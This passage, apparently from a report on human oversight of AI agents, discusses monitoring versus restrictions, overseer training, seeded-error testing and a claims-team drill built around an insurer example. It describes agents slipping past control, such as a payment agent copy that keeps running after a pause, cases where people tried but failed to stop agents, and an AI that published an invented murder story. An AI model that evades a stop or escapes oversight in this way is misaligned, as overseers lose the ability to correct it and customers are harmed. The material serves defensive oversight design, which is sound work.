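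Those monitors look for forbidden content in a model's output, so the insurer might not achieve the same saving when it monitors handoffs. Anything the light check misses also never reaches the full analysis. The 1% covers only computing, and paying people to review the alerts may cost far more, especially if the monitor raises many false alarms.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. Anthropic describes isolated environments as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. People will look for ways around restrictions that are too tight. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

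In practice, companies combine restrictions with monitoring. OpenAI's own coding agents can reach expected internet destinations but need approval for unfamiliar ones. Most actions run freely within those limits, and a second agent reviews requests to go beyond them. OpenAI reports that Codex now stops for a person about 200 times less often than when people approve its requests themselves, and that the reviewing agent approves about 99% of the requests it sees. The restrictions make monitoring easier because there are fewer actions to examine.

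The insurer should therefore start by removing permissions that its agents do not need, which makes some failures impossible, so nobody has to catch them. The $2,000 limit and the daily cap will contain some failures that nobody predicted, but they will not stop a customer who splits $6,000 of damage into four claims. Catching that customer requires a monitor that adds up each customer's claims, and a person would still have to find out whether the customer had four burst pipes or one.

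## What training do teams need, and does it work?

Teams need training specific to each person's role, which a course on how language models work doesn't provide. A claims handler checking whether a customer had four burst pipes or one has to know what a plumber's invoice normally looks like and where to find the original documents. A deputy has to be able to stop four agents at once, and an engineer has to be able to explain afterwards what the agents did.

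### What each group must be able to do

| Group | Who this is at the insurer | What they must be able to do | How they can practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers | Claims handlers | Judge a request from the original documents, and refuse it if evidence is missing | Review sound claims mixed with known errors |
| Operators | Deputies on duty | Recognise a failing system, stop it and confirm that it has stopped | Handle surprise faults on a copy of the system |
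| Engineers | Product team | Find the first wrong step in a trace and repair it | Diagnose old incidents without seeing the answer |
| Risk staff | Risk staff | Work out which assumptions in the assessment were wrong | Revise the assessment after each drill |
| Leaders | Head of claims, chief executive | Decide whether to resume when some facts are missing | Make the decision in a drill, against the clock |

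*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is right, from oversight experts, who have learned to detect AI failures. The insurer's handlers are domain experts, and its deputies need to become oversight experts.

Leaders may need practice more than they expect. A head of claims who resumes payments too early restarts the losses, and has to decide while customers are complaining about the delay. A deputy who stops payments without good reason does less harm, because the delays are annoying but easy to put right.

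### What Singapore and the EU ask for

IMDA advises organisations to teach overseers the common ways agents fail, such as inconsistent reasoning or reliance on an outdated policy. It warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. Reviewers also need expertise in the work itself, since someone who can't program can't judge whether an agent's code is robust. IMDA recommends refreshers on new features and common mistakes, and enough practice for staff to keep their core job skills.

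In one of its case studies, X0PA, which sells recruitment software, teaches recruiters about its agents' specific weaknesses. The agents may misinterpret unusual careers, and they give less confident results for candidates with little recorded history. The equivalent for a claims handler would be a list of the invoice formats that the intake agent tends to misread.

The EU's legal duty is broader but weaker. When the AI Act's literacy duty took effect in February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has required them only to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". The measures must take account of what staff already know and how they will use the system, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The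 duty applies whether or not the system is high-risk, so it would apply to an insurer in the EU that uses AI to handle burst-pipe claims.

National authorities could enforce this duty from 2 August 2026, according to 9am.works, a business blog that relays the European Commission's guidance. They are more likely to act if they can trace an incident to a lack of training.

The Act requires more for high-risk systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. The system's design must let those people understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. These duties, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, will not apply before December 2027.

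The Act sets no test or number of training hours, and *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) reports disagreement over what the required skills and training entail. An insurer could probably meet the literacy duty with a good general course and still not know whether its claims handlers would notice a swapped date.

### Does teaching people about AI make them better supervisors?

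General AI training does not remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Doctors who received correct advice scored 84.9% on average. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented an even larger drop.

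Professional experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but experts are still vulnerable to them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

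The closest thing to a training trial for supervising agents is a laboratory experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-six people completed two rounds of three programming tasks with a coding agent. One task in each round contained a silent defect, a planted error that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round. After seeing how their first three solutions had actually performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second.

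That is a large improvement for very little training, but the study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the tasks and software. Participants also still missed nearly half of the defects in the second round.

Knowledge of the work also seemed to matter more than familiarity with agents. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 16.7%, though both groups were small. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. The insurer should therefore look for its approvers among experienced claims handlers rather than frequent users of AI agents.

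Another approach is to teach people where a particular model tends to fail. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 people, who judged whether they would rely on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, for each of 20 questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was 0.88 standard deviations, a large effect. This study also lacked a comparison group.

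The lessons sometimes misled people. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy at predicting failures fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that did not fit. An earlier study of similar teaching also found no improvement in the answers people and the model produced together. Knowing that the intake agent misreads dates helps a handler only if the handler can find the right date.

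No controlled trial appears to have tested training for people who supervise several connected agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says researchers are only beginning to study how users oversee AI systems in real settings. Rheault and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, call human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI in their field. They want developers to create training with measurable results alongside each system. Until controlled trials exist, the insurer has to borrow from industries with longer experience of rare failures.

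### What pilots and security teams practise

Airlines train pilots in simulators because real engine failures are too rare and too dangerous to learn from. Practice works less well if pilots know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they regularly practised. The pilots responded well when the emergencies arrived in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

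In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) found that pilots who had practised with varied, unpredictable faults coped better with a later surprise than pilots who had practised with predictable ones. Similarly, a claims team that rehearses the same inflated invoice every quarter would probably get very good at spotting that invoice but be less prepared for an unfamiliar problem than a team that practises with varied ones.

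Airlines also train crews in crew resource management, which teaches them to share information, divide tasks and question a captain's decision. A meta-analysis of 16 evaluations by O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008) found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. An effect on accidents is much harder to show because accidents are so rare. This training could still suit the claims team, where a junior handler may be the first to notice a problem and then have to persuade a deputy that it is real.

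NIST's 2006 guide to exercises describes the two main ways cybersecurity teams rehearse. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident, which can reveal that two managers each expected the other to call the bank. In a functional exercise, they carry out their real duties in a simulated incident, which can also reveal faults that discussion can't, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Evaluations of these exercises seem to rely mostly on participants' opinions, so they offer no good estimate of how much faster a trained team responds to a real attack.

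### Seeded errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for objects in simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An approver who sees one bad claim in a hundred has the same difficulty.

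Airports respond with threat image projection, which makes threats less rare by adding a false gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was false. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to attend remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Such probes measure performance, and the paper's experiments test whether they also directly help people find rare targets.

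Screeners also take regular computer-based courses, which they need to reach and maintain good detection (*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a review of several studies). In four experiments in *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of harmless object instead of threats, and could then search effectively. This is encouraging for claims handlers, who can study ordinary invoices but can't know what the next unusual one will look like.

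An organisation can apply the airport method to other work by seeding live review with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Suppose the insurer adds two false claims a day to the 100 that need a person's approval. After 20 working days, its handlers have caught 28 of the 40 seeded claims, or 70%, along with 21 real errors. If real errors are as easy to catch as seeded ones, the handlers faced about 21 / 0.7 = 30 real errors and missed about nine.

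That assumption could easily be wrong. If the seeded errors are cruder than the real ones, and handlers therefore catch only 35% of the real ones, there were 60 real errors and 39 got through. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. A handler who notices that every seeded invoice uses the same font will catch them all without getting better at finding real errors.

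The sample is also small. With 28 caught out of 40, the team's true detection rate could plausibly be between 55% and 82%. Results for individuals are even less reliable. If four handlers each see ten seeded errors, a handler whose true rate is 70% will catch five or fewer about 15% of the time. The insurer should use a month's results to judge the review process, and wait much longer before judging individual handlers.

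Seeding does not guarantee improvement either. Many companies send staff false phishing emails and give a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained employees.

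Before the insurer seeds false claims, it should assign them to invented customers and set the payment service to reject their claim numbers even if a handler approves them. It should tell staff that seeded errors exist, but not where, and give them the answer soon after each decision.

### How measures of oversight can mislead

The override rate is the share of an agent's decisions that people reject or change. A low rate can mean that reviewers are inattentive or that the agents are good. Seeded errors help show which. A team that rejects 2% of all claims but 90% of seeded errors is probably paying attention.

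How often people revise their own ratings can also understate how well they notice AI errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct assessments, but they revised their own ratings at similar rates whether the AI was wrong (21% of cases) or right (17%).

Response times can also mislead, because a handler who takes ten minutes may have been away from the screen. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Participants who succeeded also spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so software that measures activity might have rated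 them as less engaged.

A handler's assurance that everything looks fine is weak evidence, because people are often confident even when they have missed errors. Participants rated their confidence that the solution was right at four or five out of five for 79% of the silent defects they missed. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect accuracy.

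The insurer can also ask people to reconstruct an incident, then compare their accounts with the trace. This tests whether they understood the system, provided each person writes their account alone before anyone discusses the incident. However, hindsight makes events look clearer than they were at the time. Explaining a failure also matters less than stopping it quickly, so a deputy who stops payments in four minutes without knowing the cause has done better than one who explains the failure perfectly after two hours.

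### A two-hour drill for the claims team

The drill uses a copy of the claims system that cannot pay anyone. Claims arrive at the normal pace of 42 an hour, because a faster stream would make the faults easier to see. Participants know it is a drill, but not what will go wrong or when. After a ten-minute briefing, the system runs for 80 minutes. Everyone then spends ten minutes writing down what happened, followed by 20 minutes discussing it.

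The organisers inject three failures, one after another. The times are limits in minutes from the start of each failure.

| Failure | What the team can see | Notice | Stop | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The assessment agent adds $730 to every payment | The average payment rises, though each claim looks plausible | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 2. The assessment agent swaps days and months and refuses valid claims | Two customers complain, five minutes apart; no alert appears | 12 | 15 | 25 |
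| 3. The payment agent pays some claims twice, and a forgotten second copy keeps running after the pause | Duplicate payments continue while the screen reads "paused" | 5 | 12 | 20 |

For the first failure, the organisers switch off the automatic halt to see what people would do if the halt itself broke. If the team has not fixed a failure by its last time limit, the organisers end it. This leaves ten minutes of normal running, when they send several large but genuine storm claims. If the team stops the system because of these claims, it has learned to be suspicious of everything.

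The third failure is included because a stop command does not always work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 failures in interactions between people and agents. In 42 of them, someone recognised the problem and tried to stop the agent or hand over to a person, but did not regain control.

Each role has a different decision to make:

| Role | Failure 1 | Failure 2 | Failure 3 |
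|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | Pause payments now, or wait for more evidence? | Is this one mistake or a pattern? | Trust the screen, or look for new payments? |
| Deputy | Stop everything, or lower the payment limit? | Stop only refusals, or payments too? | Ask security staff to withdraw the agent's credentials? |
| Product team | Reverse the latest update before proving that it is the cause? | Change the intake agent or the assessment agent? | Is it safe to restart while payments are in transit? |
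| Risk staff | Did the assessment assume a faster response? | Which control should have caught this? | Which other agents might survive a pause? |
| Head of claims | Resume with a lower limit? | Reopen every refusal since the fault began? | Resume before the team has found every copy? |

The organisers need to define the times strictly. A failure counts as noticed when someone reports it to a colleague. It counts as stopped when the last wrong action ends, which may be after someone presses the stop button. The system counts as restored when it processes claims correctly again and staff have a complete list of affected customers.

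### Using the results

Suppose the team notices the first failure after nine minutes but does not stop it until minute 24, because the handler believes that only a deputy can pause payments. At the normal pace, the overpayments total about $12,300, compared with $7,700 for a stop at 15 minutes. If the risk assessment assumed 15 minutes, the insurer should replace that figure with 24 until a later drill justifies a lower one. The head of claims must then decide again whether the residual risk is acceptable.

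The second failure might go worse if two handlers each take a complaint, treat it as an isolated mistake and never discuss it with each other. If the assessment lists customer complaints as a way of detecting wrong refusals, that control has failed. The insurer could add a software check on dates, have a person review a sample of refusals, and put both complaints in a shared log. It should treat the result as a change trigger, even though the system hasn't changed, because the evidence for the old assessment is now weaker.

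A good result proves less than a bad one, because a team that catches all three failures could still miss many others. A team with only a 37% chance of catching each failure would catch all three about 5% of the time. The insurer should run a different drill every quarter, and another soon after any important repair. New model versions may fail in new ways, so the handlers' list of known errors needs updating with each one.

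Drills should be frequent because vigilance may fade quickly. In the coding experiment, participants who had just seen an obvious failure fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the next task. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only one of 11. The samples were small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but an annual course seems unlikely to keep people vigilant all year.

### When the task is too fast or too large

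Some failures leave people no time to use their training. In 60 of the 695 cases in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect. For example, NewsBreak's AI published an invented story about a Christmas Day murder, which spread online until the local police debunked it. Software that held such stories until someone approved them would have helped more than having staff read them faster.

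The number of alerts also limits how much training can help. The insurer's broadest monitor would raise 209 alerts a day. If training cut the time for each from three minutes to two, a reviewer would still need seven hours without a break to check them all. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If training doubled that rate, they would still miss nearly three-quarters, whereas the automated monitor missed 11%.

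Training can help, but there is good reason not to rely on it alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which people search for cues that something is wrong. Training can direct their attention to the right cues, and a better display can make those cues easier to see. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a display with 72 doctors who had already received AI training. Some saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on assessments by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw the advice alone, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

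Drills can show where training has reached its limit. If rested, experienced handlers keep missing the same kind of failure after several rounds of practice, the insurer should stop relying on them to catch it. The insurer can instead have software check for that failure, lower the payment limit or slow the system down.

### Keeping the skills to take over

If a team stops its agents, people have to do the work. But as agents take over simple claims, new handlers no longer get the cases they would have learned from, and experienced ones get out of practice. IMDA warns that staff may eventually be unable to carry out critical processes when agents fail.

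Medicine offers some evidence that people who work with AI can lose skills quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workloads may explain part of the fall.

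Some skills fade more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly intact even if they rarely practised it, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. By analogy, a claims handler might still remember how to fill in a claim form but struggle to notice that the invoice, the policy and the customer's story are inconsistent.

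The insurer could have each of its four handlers assess three claims a week from the original documents, without seeing the agents' answer. Some of these should be small claims that no person normally sees. At 40 minutes per claim, this would take eight hours a week in total. The handlers' decisions would also be an independent check on the agents.

Even so, four handlers working seven hours a day could assess only 42 claims by hand, and the system receives 1,000. The insurer would need about 95 people to assess them all. It should decide before a failure which 42 claims its handlers will take first, such as those from families whose homes are uninhabitable, and how long the other customers can wait.
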